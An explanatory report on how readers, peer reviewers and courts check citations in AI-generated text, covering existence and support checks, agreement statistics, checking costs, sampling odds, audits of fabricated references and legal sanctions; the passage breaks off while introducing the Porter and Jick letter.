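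It is usually easier to confirm that a source supports a claim than to rule it out. A clear supporting passage nearly settles the question, but a reader who finds none may have missed it. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) allowed for this in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, in which three professional annotators checked 1,913 claims from AI answers against web pages. If one annotator found evidence for or against a claim and another answered that there was not enough information, the study used the verdict with evidence.

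Finally, the reader judges the scope and strength of the claim. Haddad's walkers finished three hours before bed, so the trial doesn't support "even just before bed". "Do not harm" may also be too strong. If Haddad compared only 24 people and found no significant difference, a modest harm could have gone unnoticed. This citation would get "partially supported", one of the six grades of support.

Some support checks take less work. In an example from *Deep FinResearch Bench*, an AI report gave February 2024 as the date when the UK's competition regulator closed an investigation into Amazon, and cited the regulator's page about the case. The timetable on that page gives the closing date as 3 November, so a reader can reject the February date after checking one line.

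### How often checkers agree

Two careful people can follow these steps and reach different verdicts. Researchers measure this with a statistic called kappa, which allows for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (P − C) / (1 − C)

P is the share of cases on which checkers agree. C is the share on which they would agree if each assigned verdicts at random, in the proportions the checkers actually used. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Cohen's kappa is for two checkers, and Fleiss' kappa is for three or more and averages agreement over every pair.

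A study of medical advice about a birth defect of the penis, *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, gives figures that show how the formula works. Two reviewers independently sorted the references in AI answers into categories such as verifiable and fabricated. They agreed on 80.9% of 157 records, and Cohen's kappa was 0.702, which implies that they would have agreed on about 36% by chance:

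(0.809 − 0.359) / (1 − 0.359) = 0.702

People also disagree about whether a reference exists. In this case, that was partly because many of the "references" were vague mentions of a guideline, and the reviewers had to decide how to classify them. They would probably have agreed more often about complete references with titles.

The three annotators in the study by He and colleagues had backgrounds in information science and revised their guidelines after each of several practice rounds. Their Fleiss' kappa for the six grades of support was 0.748, which is conventionally called "substantial" agreement. If chance agreement was about 50%, which is plausible because most of the citations were accurate, two annotators would have disagreed on about one in eight citations. Trained people with written rules and the full text therefore still differ fairly often.

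Merging the six grades into three (accurate, minor error and major error) raised kappa only to 0.752. This suggests the annotators disagreed mainly about whether there was an error or how serious it was, and less about which kind of major error it was.

*VeriTrail* (2025) reviewed the claims on which its paid annotators had disagreed, and found that some disagreements came from errors and others from reasonable differences in reading the claim or the evidence. Finding the relevant passage seems to be a large part of the difficulty. When Niwa and colleagues gave two new annotators 50 claims together with the passage behind each original verdict, both agreed with that verdict on 94% of the claims. This task was easier than the original one because someone had already found the passage.

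### What the checks cost

Suppose an answer has 28 citations, and assume half a minute for each existence check and ten minutes for each support check.

- Existence: 28 × 0.5 = 14 minutes
- Support: 28 × 10 = 280 minutes, or 4 hours 40 minutes

On these assumptions, checking support takes twenty times as long. Researchers have timed several similar tasks, and most took much less than ten minutes.

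The shortest checking times come from short texts. In *Attributable by Construction* (2026), a study of AI-written news summaries, annotators took 31 seconds to verify a claim when the citation led to a whole document or passage, and 14 seconds when it led to the exact words. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 members of the public to check facts that an AI system had supposedly extracted from popular articles about endangered animals. Participants who had the whole article took 45.8 seconds per correct judgment.

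Checks against several sources take longer. Annotators in the study by Niwa and colleagues spent 294 hours on 5,856 judgments, about three minutes each, although they were given up to ten web pages for each claim. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), 22 people chose claims to check in articles based on data, with software to help them. They averaged 6.0 verdicts in a 24.3-minute session, or about four minutes per verdict, including time spent reading and choosing claims.

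| Task | Time per judgment | Time for 28 |
|---|---|---|
| News summary against the cited document | 31 seconds | 14 minutes |
| Extracted fact against a short popular article | 46 seconds | 21 minutes |
| Claim against up to ten collected web pages | 3 minutes | 1 hour 24 minutes |
| Claim in an article based on data | 4 minutes | 1 hour 53 minutes |
| Claim against an academic paper (assumed) | 10 minutes | 4 hours 40 minutes |

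Ten minutes is therefore too long for an ordinary web page. It may be about right for a journal article, because none of the timed tasks required people to get hold of a paper and read it for a condition like Haddad's bedtime. But the ten minutes and the ratio of twenty to one are both assumptions. At three minutes per support check, the ratio is six to one.

How an answer uses its sources also affects how long it takes to check. Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, timed 31 paid annotators as they checked cited sentences from seven systems. Reworded quotations took over 40% longer to check than exact ones. Sentences from a system that wrote its answer first and found sources afterwards took three times as long as quotations. That system averaged more than three citations per cited sentence, compared with 1.2 for the quotations, so the annotators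 had more to read.

Half a minute is probably too short to check a fabricated reference, because the reader has to keep searching before concluding that the paper doesn't exist. If two of the 28 references took ten minutes each, the total time for checking existence would rise from 14 minutes to 33. The Michigan students often spent more than an hour validating references and combining the AI text with their own, and 47% of the 456 references they received had at least one false detail. That hour covers more than existence checks, so it can't replace the assumed time per reference.

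### Checking a sample

Few readers will spend hours on one answer, but they can check a few citations at random. Let f be the share of citations that are bad in a particular way, and s the checker's catch rate, the probability of noticing the fault in a bad citation. One random check exposes a problem with probability f·s and misses with probability 1 − f·s. If the checks are independent, all k of them miss with probability (1 − f·s)^k, so:

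chance of exposing a problem = 1 − (1 − f·s)^k

Animal health researchers use the same formula to look for rare infections. In *Baseline molecular surveillance of monkeypox virus in wildlife and exotic animals*, researchers in Thailand tested 1,248 stored samples. If 0.5% of the animals had carried the virus and the test were perfect (s = 1), the chance of at least one positive would have been 1 − 0.995^1248, or 99.8%.

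Suppose a reader checks five citations. In the first case, each citation has a 5% chance of being fabricated, and the reader notices every fabrication. In the second, each has a 25% chance of not supporting its claim, and the reader notices half of those citations.

- Fabricated: 1 − (1 − 0.05 × 1)^5 = 23%
- Unsupportive: 1 − (1 − 0.25 × 0.5)^5 = 49%

Unsupportive sources are harder to notice than fabricated references, but a reader finds them sooner because there are five times as many. With these shares, the reader would find fabricated references sooner only if they missed more than 80% of the unsupportive sources.

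That comparison doesn't account for how long each check takes. At half a minute each, a reader can check whether all 28 citations exist in 14 minutes, and the chance that at least one is fabricated is 1 − 0.95^28, or 76%. Five support checks take 15 minutes at three minutes each, or 50 minutes at ten minutes each. Existence checks may therefore still be more likely to expose a problem in the same amount of time.

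The 50% catch rate is an assumption, but the experiment by Irons and colleagues allows a rough estimate of real rates. They made about 30% of the answers wrong on purpose. Based on their figures for overall accuracy and for how often participants accepted an answer, participants caught about 74% of the wrong answers when they had the full article, about 81% with three retrieved paragraphs, and about 41% with only an AI-written explanation. In the example, a catch rate of 74% would raise the reader's chance of exposing an unsupportive source from 49% to 64%, and a catch rate of 41% would lower it to 41%. But some of the planted errors were obvious, such as placing a Scottish study in Canada, so readers would probably catch fewer cases like Haddad's.

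A catch rate of 1 for fabricated references is also optimistic. The Michigan students were told to verify their references, but 49% of their final reports contained fabricated ones.

Catch rates also depend on how long people look. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, a paper on the time that AI saves, models checking as a search. If a fault takes an average of m minutes to find, the chance of finding it within V minutes is:

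s = 1 − e^(−V/m)

In one of Lijo's examples, m is five minutes. Suppose m is also five minutes for unsupportive sources, and a reader has 30 minutes, needs two minutes to open each source, and is checking an answer in which 25% of the sources are unsupportive.

| Sources checked | Reading time for each | Catch rate | Chance of exposing a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 minutes | 80% | 49% |
| 5 | 4 minutes | 55% | 52% |
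| 10 | 1 minute | 18% | 37% |

Checking three sources and checking five give similar results, but rushing through ten is clearly worse. In the formula, every minute of reading is equally likely to reveal the fault, which is doubtful for a paper whose decisive detail is in the methods section.

A few clean checks are weak evidence that the rest of the citations are good. If the reader catches every bad citation they check, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of bad citations after k clean checks is 1 − 0.05^(1/k). Five clean checks leave a rate of up to 45% possible, or up to 90% if the reader catches only half of the bad citations they check. Showing that no more than 5% of a system's citations are bad would take 59 clean checks in a row, even for a reader who catches every bad one.

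These calculations depend on assumptions that often fail. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024), in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*, list the equivalent assumptions for animal disease: a perfect test, the same risk of infection for every animal, and the same chance of being tested. Citations also vary in risk, and faults tend to occur together when they have a common cause, such as a bad summary used for a whole paragraph. Checking five citations from that paragraph gives less information than checking five from different parts of the answer. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* corrects for such clusters by dividing the sample size by 1 + (b − 1)ρ, where b is the number of checks per cluster and ρ measures how alike the members of a cluster are. If ρ is 0.2, five checks in one paragraph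 give about as much information as three independent ones.

The small number of citations in an answer matters less. The formula assumes an unlimited number, but if 7 of the 28 citations are unsupportive, the exact chance of exposing at least one with five checks and a catch rate of 50% is 50%, compared with the formula's 49%.

Readers can also choose which citations to check. He and colleagues suggest starting with those behind central conclusions, numbers and decisions about method, where an error would do the most damage. A reader who picks the most suspicious citations will probably find a bad one sooner than the formula predicts, but can't use the share of bad ones in that sample to estimate how many are in the rest of the answer.

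## What readers, peer reviewers and courts have caught

The odds of exposing a bad citation depend on someone checking a few of them. In experiments, most readers open no sources at all.

### Readers

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, built a question-answering website and paid 303 people to use it. Each participant asked ten questions of their own. GPT-4 wrote the answers, and the site shortened them to three sentences and added zero, one or five numbered citations. Some participants got links that a Google search had returned for the answer. Others got irrelevant links, taken at random from other people's questions. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

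Readers trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, and five citations raised trust no more than one did. Ding and colleagues report that even random links increased trust, though less than relevant ones.

Participants could check a citation by hovering over its number, which displayed the web address. They did so for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%). Answers with random links that participants had checked averaged 7.55 for trust, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations. The difference is not statistically significant, but the reported test implies a margin of error of about 0.4 points. Answers with checked random links may therefore have been trusted about half a point less than answers without citations, or slightly more.

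Checking may not have lowered trust, because people who already doubted an answer were probably more likely to check it. The check was also very shallow. Someone who asks about the moon and sees the address of a recipe site can tell that something is wrong, but an address would not reveal that the sleep trial Petrov never measured how long people slept. Even the relevant links may not have supported the answers, since the site searched for them after GPT-4 finished writing.

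Readers also seldom check references when asked to judge an answer. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, had 12 undergraduates use nine AI systems and evaluate the accuracy of the answers, without mentioning the references. The students paid the most attention to ChatGPT's references, but hovered over only about 22% of them and clicked on about 12%. Satisfaction mostly stayed above 4 out of 5, even with systems whose references the researchers had rated poorly. The sample was small and came from one university, but the result agrees with the larger studies.

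ChatGPT gave an average of 9.5 references per answer in that study, so a click rate of 12% means opening about one source per answer. If a quarter of the sources are unsupportive and readers notice half of those, as in the earlier example, a reader who opens one source will notice a problem about 12% of the time.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when people open the sources. In the first study, 16 people answered factual and mathematical questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. One question was how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if each square held twice as many as the one before. ChatGPT got the size of the board wrong. One participant accepted its answer at first, then checked the sources and corrected it.

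Participants checked sources in 30 tasks. In seven of these they gave the right answer although ChatGPT had been wrong, and in four they submitted ChatGPT's wrong answer, so they caught about seven errors out of eleven. This rate leaves out the other tasks because in many of them ChatGPT was right and there was no error to catch.

The second study was much larger, and its readers did worse. Kim and colleagues gave 308 people eight difficult factual questions, each with two possible answers and a response from a fictional AI system called Theta. Participants did not know that half of Theta's answers were wrong. Half of the responses included three links to real, relevant and generally accurate pages. A wrong answer with such links is much like a claim with a contradicted citation, because the linked pages usually contain evidence against the answer.

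Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link still gave the right answer only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had links but didn't open them.

Theta gave a wrong answer with links 616 times. Participants opened a link in 154 of these cases and then answered correctly in about 57, or 9% of the total. They would have answered some of the 57 correctly anyway, so they probably caught fewer than 9% of the errors by opening a source. People did far better in the experiment by Irons and colleagues, but their task was to check facts against a text already on the screen.

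When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, links also raised participants' confidence from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale. Participants overcame 31.8% of wrong answers that had links alone, but only 23.1% of those that had both links and an explanation. The lower figure is more realistic because ordinary chatbots nearly always explain their answers.

### Peer reviewers

GPTZero listed 100 fabricated references from at least 53 NeurIPS 2025 papers, each of which had three or more reviewers (Goldman, 2026, *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*). The conference's board told Goldman that it had instructed reviewers that year to flag hallucinations.

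The board also argued that a wrong reference does not necessarily invalidate a paper, because an author may have given a model a partial description of a real source and asked it to format the entry. This would explain a reference like "Mineclip", where the citing authors had a real paper in mind, but it is less convincing for an article credited to the placeholder names "John Smith and Jane Doe".

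NeurIPS received 21,575 valid submissions in 2025, about 75% more than in 2023, which leaves reviewers little time for reference lists. Spot checks would not help much. If one of a paper's 40 references is fabricated and three reviewers each check five at random, there is a 33% chance that at least one of them checks the fabricated reference (1 − (35/40)^3).

The 53 papers are 1.1% of those GPTZero scanned, and the true share may be higher. In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) used their own software to check the accepted papers of four computer science conferences. They counted works that do not exist and real works with substantially wrong author lists, and ignored errors in the year or venue. In 2025, about one in twenty papers at NeurIPS and at USENIX Security, a computer security conference, had at least two references that were probably hallucinated. Some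 award-winning papers had them too. Different standards of proof may explain part of the gap between 1% and 5%, since a GPTZero employee confirmed every reference by hand, while Russinovich and colleagues counted "likely" cases.

Reviewers for the 2026 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) found many nonexistent references, and the organizers rejected the submissions that contained them. The organizers then ran software over the final versions of the accepted papers, and senior members of the program committee examined everything it flagged. They confirmed nonexistent references in more than 100 papers that had passed review, and rejected those papers too. The association's executive later decided that the affected papers would have to go through the normal resubmission process.

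These numbers don't show how good reviewers are at catching fabricated references. Measuring that requires counts of both the papers they caught and the papers they missed, and the ACL organizers said only that reviewers caught "many." *HalluCitation Matters*, which found about 300 papers with such references at language technology conferences, had the same problem. It covered mainly accepted papers because access to review materials is restricted, and it asked conferences to release rejected papers and reviews.

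### Estimating the total from a baseline

In a large audit, most of the references that a search fails to find can be real. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors* checked 5,514 citations from AI survey papers against two indexes and found no match for 939, or 17%. It attributed 78.5% of these failures to errors in extracting the reference from the paper and 16.4% to broken DOIs. The remaining 5.1%, about 48 citations, resembled nothing in the indexes. Counting all 939 as fabricated would have overstated the number of fabrications about twentyfold.

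Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, avoided this problem by not trying to decide which references are fabricated. They audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four collections: arXiv, bioRxiv (biology preprints), SSRN (preprints in social science, law and the humanities) and PubMed Central (published biomedical articles). They processed the references in four steps:

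1. They searched for each title in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, which matched 95.1% of the references.
2. An AI model removed entries that were probably not academic works, which cut the unmatched share to 2.33%.
3. They extracted the remaining titles again, more carefully, and repeated the search. The unmatched share fell to 1.54%.
4. They looked up what was left in Google Scholar.

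Some real references fail all four steps, for example because no index covers them. Language models can't be responsible for failures from before people used them, so Zhao and colleagues treated the unmatched share up to late 2022 as the ordinary error rate. It had been fairly stable until then. They estimated the excess with a regression, but the idea is a subtraction:

excess in month t = (unmatched share in month t) − (unmatched share before language models)

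Suppose 1.0% of references went unmatched in 2021 and 1.4% in 2025. The estimated share of fabricated references is the difference, 0.4% of all references. That is about 29% (0.4 / 1.4) of the unmatched references in 2025. The method can't be used to identify which ones are fabricated, so it can't be used to accuse an author.

| Collection | Excess share of references, August 2025 | Estimated fabricated references that month |
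|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Zhao and colleagues estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 fabricated references in 2025. Their data for that year ended in August, so they assumed that the trend continued through December. The estimate also depends heavily on PubMed Central, which accounts for almost two thirds of the August total. They examined only a tenth of the recent papers there, and the monthly figure appears to be scaled up from that sample.

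The main weakness of the method is its assumption that the ordinary error rate has stayed the same. If authors now cite more very recent work, or more material outside the indexes, the share of unmatched references would rise without any fabrication. The timing and the pattern across fields count against this as the main explanation. The steepest rise began in mid-2024, and the excess was larger in arXiv subfields where the abstracts had more signs of AI writing. The correlation was 0.44, so AI writing accounts for only about a fifth of the variation between subfields. Individual papers with more signs of AI writing also had more unmatched references.

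Other features of the method make the estimate too low. It checks only titles, so a composite reference that puts the wrong authors on a real title counts as real. The Google Scholar step also accepts any title that several papers have cited, so a ghost reference such as Williamson and Piattoeva's would pass.

The rise came while models were getting better at citing. Newer models may fabricate a smaller share of their references, but far more authors now use models to write their reference lists.

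The fabricated references were spread thinly across papers. On arXiv, the share of papers with a few unmatched references (up to 10% of the list) rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. Reviewers are less likely to notice one bad entry among forty good ones than a list that is mostly invented.

Papers by single authors and small teams had higher rates of fabricated references than papers by large teams. Coauthors may catch some bad references, but small teams may also rely more on AI. Senior authors of affected papers tended to be less experienced. On arXiv, they had published 62.1% fewer papers before 2023 than senior authors of comparable papers. Identifiable people named in fabricated references had 68.8% more publications than people named in comparable real references. Reviewers are therefore more likely to recognize the names,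 which may make a fabricated reference seem real.

### What moderation and journals remove

arXiv's moderators, with help from software, reject some manuscripts before they appear. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 of these and found that by August 2025 about 2.2% of their references were fabricated, 4.5 times the rate in accepted manuscripts. Even so, 78.8% of all the fabricated references submitted to arXiv were in manuscripts it accepted.

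Moderators do not systematically check reference lists, so they probably stopped most of the 21.2% for other faults, which manuscripts with fabricated references tend to have.

Zhao and colleagues checked the published versions, in PubMed Central, of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references. They estimate that 85.3% of the fabricated references remained after peer review and editing. The estimate covers only preprints that a journal accepted, so journals may catch somewhat more than this estimate implies if editors rejected other preprints because of their references.

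One figure comes from arXiv and the other from bioRxiv, which have different authors and screening, so their product, about 67%, is not a reliable estimate of the share of fabricated references that pass both stages.

The rate of fabricated references was clearly higher in the lowest tenth of journals by scientific impact and clearly lower in the highest tenth. Between those extremes, the rate ranged from 0.11% to 0.24%, with no consistent trend as impact rose.

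Almost all of this evidence is about whether cited sources exist. Nobody has audited millions of papers to check whether real sources support the claims they are cited for, so the record of what peer reviewers miss covers only fabricated references.

### Courts

Opposing lawyers usually read the other side's brief closely. In the 2023 case *Mata v. Avianca*, the airline's lawyers told the court that decisions cited by the other side, which ChatGPT had invented, did not exist. In her order in *Leiske*, Will notes that the judge in *Mata* found bad faith because the lawyers who cited the cases kept defending them after that warning.

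In *Leiske*, the plaintiffs filed their brief on January 22, 2026, and the defendants pointed out its fabrications in their reply five days later. The defendants also caught the false descriptions that remained in the corrected version. They told the court that the plaintiffs had treated the errors as typographical when correcting them, and that another set of the plaintiffs' briefs had similar problems.

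The plaintiffs' lawyers then complained that their opponents should have discussed the errors with them before going to the court, and had used the errors to gain a "litigation advantage". Will rejected the complaint. Courts expect the parties to talk first when they might settle a dispute themselves, but she saw nothing to negotiate when a lawyer has given a court false citations.

*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the lawyer who signed the brief chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a trial of Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool. He used it to draft and condense arguments, left the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, and filed the brief without verifying the authorities himself. In November 2026, Will ordered him to pay $2,500. She spared the firm because it had a written policy requiring an experienced lawyer to review AI output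 and had trained more than 200 employees.

The brief came from a search-augmented tool. The firm had a policy on this risk and two people checked the citations, but the opponents were the first to report the errors. The plaintiffs still won the underlying dispute, which suggests that a bad citation need not change the outcome of a case and that an opponent with less at stake might not have pursued the errors.

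Judges find some bad citations themselves, as Will did when she searched Westlaw for An's quotation. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a federal court in Delaware found AI-generated authorities in a brief. The magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules and issued $3,000 sanctions against two of them.

Some lawyers try to hide their use of AI after someone has found the errors. Brinsa describes a federal prosecutor who filed a document with invented quotations and false accounts of court decisions. When the court ordered the government to respond, he said he had filed a draft by mistake and did not mention that he had used AI. The Justice Department's Office of Professional Responsibility, which investigates the department's lawyers, found that he had knowingly violated his duty to be honest with the court.

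Reuters identified at least three American cases in which judges acknowledged that their rulings contained material fabricated by AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bill Targets Judges Who Use Fabricated Legal Sources* (2026). In some of these cases, staff had prepared the work.

### Why counts of caught errors cannot give rates

Damien Charlotin's database of more than 2,000 decisions is the largest record of what courts have caught. It separates fabricated authorities, false quotations and misrepresented authorities, which match three of the four questions for sorting bad citations (existence, quoted words and support). One decision can involve all three, as *Leiske* did, so adding the category totals would count some decisions more than once.

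The database can show that each kind of error happens and how courts respond. It can't show how common each kind is, because an error has to clear several hurdles before it appears there:

recorded cases = F × f × s × w

F is the number of filings, and f is the share that contain a given fault. As before, s is the catch rate, here the chance that an opponent or a judge notices the fault, and w is the chance that a noticed fault leads to a written decision included in the database. The database shows only the product of these four terms. The next table uses invented numbers to show how misleading that product can be.

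| | Invented cases | Real cases, falsely described |
|---|---|---|
| Filings | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Filings with the fault | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Someone notices | 90%, or 900 | 20%, or 600 |
| A recorded decision follows | 50%, or 450 | 10%, or 60 |

In this example, the database would contain more than seven times as many invented cases as false descriptions, although false descriptions are three times as common. The figure for w in the last column is low because an opponent who thinks a brief misreads a real case will usually say so in reply, and the judge will decide who is right without calling it misconduct.

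Growth in the database is also hard to interpret. The number of entries could rise because models make more errors, more lawyers use them, or judges and opponents have learned what to look for. Brinsa reports a Stanford study of 127,518 complaints (the documents that open civil cases) filed in four county courts. In Santa Clara County, California, the estimated share of complaints filed by lawyers that showed signs of AI assistance rose from about 5% in 2024 to about a third in 2026. That increase could multiply the recorded errors several times even if each AI-assisted filing were no worse than before.

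The extent of AI use is uncertain. Changing one setting in the detection software raised the share of complaints flagged as AI-written from about 10% to about 98% in one Santa Clara sample. The researchers calibrated their estimates against documented hallucination cases to reduce this problem.

Zhao and colleagues could estimate a rate for academic papers because they examined every reference in a collection, including those that nobody had complained about. A comparable study of court filings would have to check every citation in a random sample, including those that no opponent had challenged.

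### Rules about existence and rules about misdescription

The ACL organizers stated that authors must confirm the "existence and relevance" of every source, but they rejected papers only for references that do not exist. An author could have avoided rejection by replacing an invented reference with a real but irrelevant one.

Legal rules tend to be broader. Under Rule 11(b) of Delaware's Court of Chancery, anyone who files a document certifies that, as far as they know after a reasonable inquiry, its legal arguments rest on existing law. In *Leiske*, Will applied the rule to invented statements of law as well as invented cases. The certification Will had earlier required of An also covers whether sources support what they are cited for, but it binds only An.

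State Senator Michelle Hinchey's bill, S.10741, would extend a similar standard to judges in New York. Post-Journal's *New bill aims to keep AI out of court opinions* (2026) reports that it would add a section to the state's Judiciary Law prohibiting judges from using fabricated legal authority in their rulings. Brinsa reports that using AI would not in itself be misconduct, so the headline goes further than the bill. Someone who cited the headline as evidence that New York plans to ban AI from court opinions would be citing a real source for an unsupported claim.

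Hinchey introduced the bill on November 16, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny, the bill's definition of fabricated authority includes nonexistent sources and seriously false descriptions of real ones. The error must also be material, meaning it could affect the legal analysis, the outcome or a party's substantial rights.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Invented source | Invented quotation from a real source | False description of a real source |
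|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACL's 2026 rejections | Authors | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Delaware Chancery Rule 11(b) | Anyone who files a document | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Will's order to An | One litigant | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| New York bill (not yet law) | Judges | Covered if material | Covered if material | Covered if material |

The corrected brief in *Leiske* might have satisfied a rule about existence alone, but it did not satisfy Rule 11(b).

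Conferences favor narrow rules partly because they are cheap to enforce. Russinovich and colleagues report that scanning the papers of one conference cost about four cents each. At that rate, scanning all 21,575 NeurIPS submissions for fabricated references would cost about $860, though people would still need to confirm what the software flags. Having people check whether each reference supports its claim would take about 144,000 hours, assuming 40 references per paper and ten minutes per reference. Courts can enforce a broader rule because each brief already has an opponent with a reason to read it.

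A broad rule also has to allow for honest disagreement about what a real case means. According to Brinsa, the New York bill therefore exempts good-faith interpretations of unsettled law. It also exempts immaterial clerical errors.

The bill applies only to judges who use fabricated authority "knowingly or recklessly". A judge who signs a ruling without opening the cases that a clerk found with AI might be reckless or just careless, and the bill would punish the judge only if this was reckless. It would not automatically overturn the ruling, so a party who lost because of an invented or misdescribed case would still have to challenge it through the usual procedures.

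## Is an unsupportive source harder to catch? The argument step by step

Many people who write about AI citations assume that a real source that does not support its claim is harder to catch than an invented one. According to *Understanding before verifying*, miscitations of real sources are "often more difficult to detect". UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) calls the fake case "plainer" and the misstated real case "trickier". Neither gives a measurement. The argument behind the assumption has four premises:

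1. Existence has a cheap test with a yes-or-no answer.
2. Support needs the full text, reading and judgment.
3. A link that opens on the right topic passes a quick look and reassures the reader.
4. Public indexes list what exists, and no index lists what supports what.

Conclusion: people catch unsupportive sources less often than fabricated references.

The premises are about how difficult the checks are, but the conclusion is about how often people notice a fault, which also depends on how often they run the checks.

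### Existence has a cheap test

It is easy to check whether an ordinary reference exists, provided that there is a good public index. One Canadian court remarked that checking whether a case is real takes only "a simple search on CanLII", a free database of the country's court judgments. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) quote the remark in *Who Checks the Citations?* and point out that American courts can't assume the same, because free American databases are incomplete. They tested AI models as citation checkers on material that included 132 genuine citations missing from CourtListener, a free database. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of these as hallucinated, and GPT-5 flagged 25.0%. A person without a subscription to a commercial database could easily make the same mistake.

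Composite references and ghost records weaken the premise further. Whether the reference exists is still a yes-or-no question, but a checker may need several searches and a full comparison with the record to answer it.

A more serious objection is that invented references have passed expert review in large numbers. Ansari rated an example of total fabrication "easy" to detect, yet most of the 100 fakes in the NeurIPS papers were of that type. Reviewers for another AI conference, ICLR 2026, gave some submissions with fabricated references average ratings of 8 out of 10. But the reviewers evidently didn't run the test, so these cases don't show that it takes much effort.

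But readers can discover a fabricated reference even when they aren't checking for errors. In an order quoted in *Judge admits nearly being persuaded by AI hallucinations in court filing*, Judge Wilner said he found a brief's authorities persuasive, looked them up to learn more, and discovered that they did not exist. Anyone who tries to read a fabricated source finds the fault at once, whereas someone who opens an unsupportive source still has to read it to see that it doesn't support the claim. This is probably the best reason to believe that unsupportive sources are harder to catch, because it doesn't depend on readers being suspicious.

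### Support needs reading and judgment

How much reading it takes to catch a bad citation depends on what is wrong with it. For example, an answer might claim that "adults who walk for half an hour a day sleep an hour longer" and cite one of these papers, all invented for illustration.

| Grade of support | The cited paper | The least a checker usually has to read |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | A trial of zinc tablets for colds | The title |
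| Peripheral | Petrov's trial, which timed how quickly people fell asleep | The abstract |
| Misreported | Okafor's trial, which found a gain of twenty minutes | The abstract |
| Contradicted | A trial whose walkers slept less | The abstract |
| Partially supported | A trial that found a gain of an hour, but only recruited people with insomnia | The methods section, if the abstract leaves this out |

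A reader can reject the zinc trial at a glance, but has to search to discover that a paper is invented. So the claim that unsupportive sources are harder to catch is false for obviously irrelevant ones. It is most plausible for sources that give only partial support, which may also be the most common fault. In Jeong's audit, partly supportive papers far outnumbered those that gave no support.

Partial support and misreporting vary in how hard they are to detect. For MisciteBench, Li and colleagues asked an AI model to write some bad citations that a single passage in the cited paper would disprove, and others that a checker could catch only by combining the paper's main result with its limitations and caveats.

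A domain expert may catch an unsupportive source without reading it. A sleep researcher who knows Petrov's trial will see that it can't support a claim about how long people sleep. Expertise also helps with invented papers, as when Williamson came across an article under his own name that he had never written. It isn't obvious whether expertise raises the catch rate more for unsupportive sources or for invented ones. An expert may also get their idea of a famous source from other papers that cite it, and those can be wrong.

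### A link on the right topic reassures

*Search Engines in an AI Era* (2024) studied 21 people using AI search tools. It recorded citations that did not support the statement as a problem for all of them, though apparently only a few looked closely at the sources. One participant described the usual habit: "I'll just see that there is a source. That's it."

In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) hand-labeled 256 numerical claims in research papers written by AI agents. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were real values from the agent's own files, but from the wrong experiment, metric or run. A test that checked only whether the value appeared somewhere in the files accepted 87% to 95% of these misattributed numbers. Checking that a link opens is the same kind of test, since it shows that a page exists but not that the page supports the claim.

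The rest of the answer may offer no warning either. Jeong found no detectable association between a citation to the wrong paper and whether the answer was otherwise well grounded, although the test could not rule one out. Fabricated references may be a better clue. GLM-5.1 invented far more identifiers than the other two models, and it also had the highest share of real citations that did not support their claims, at 56.7% according to one AI judge and 64.9% according to the other. That sample had only 97 citations, but it suggests that a reader who finds one invented reference in an answer should read the other sources more carefully.

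The premise applies only to readers who open the link, and in the trust experiments most readers opened no links. Readers who look only at the reference list see titles, and Marsh's invented title matches the claim better than Petrov's real one. These readers may find the fabricated reference harder to doubt.

The premise is stronger for readers who do open links. An invented reference usually leads to an error page or a different paper. Ansari rated a working link to the wrong paper "very hard" to detect, but even then the title on the page differs from the one in the reference. When a reader opens Petrov, every detail matches the reference.

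### No index lists what supports what

An index of papers needs one entry per paper, but an index of which sources support which claims would need an entry for every pair of source and claim. Nobody could complete it, because there is no limit to the new claims people can write.

The nearest substitute is the record of how later authors have cited a source. BibAgent, checking software by Li and colleagues, uses this record when a paywall blocks the cited paper. It collects sentences from open papers that cite the same source, gives more weight to influential papers, and treats their consensus as an account of what the source contains. It gives no verdict when the sentences are too few or disagree. The method depends on citing authors having read the source, but Xu and colleagues mention an estimate by Simkin and Roychowdhury that authors copy a substantial fraction of citations from other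 papers without consulting the original.

### The Porter and Jick letter

A letter to a medical journal shows how long people can go on citing a real source for a claim it doesn't support. The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the five-sentence letter, by Jane Porter and Hershel Jick, on January 10, 1980. They had examined the records of 39,946 hospital patients, of whom 11,882 had received at least one narcotic. They found four reasonably well documented cases of addiction among patients with no history of it, and concluded that addiction was rare in medical patients without such a history.

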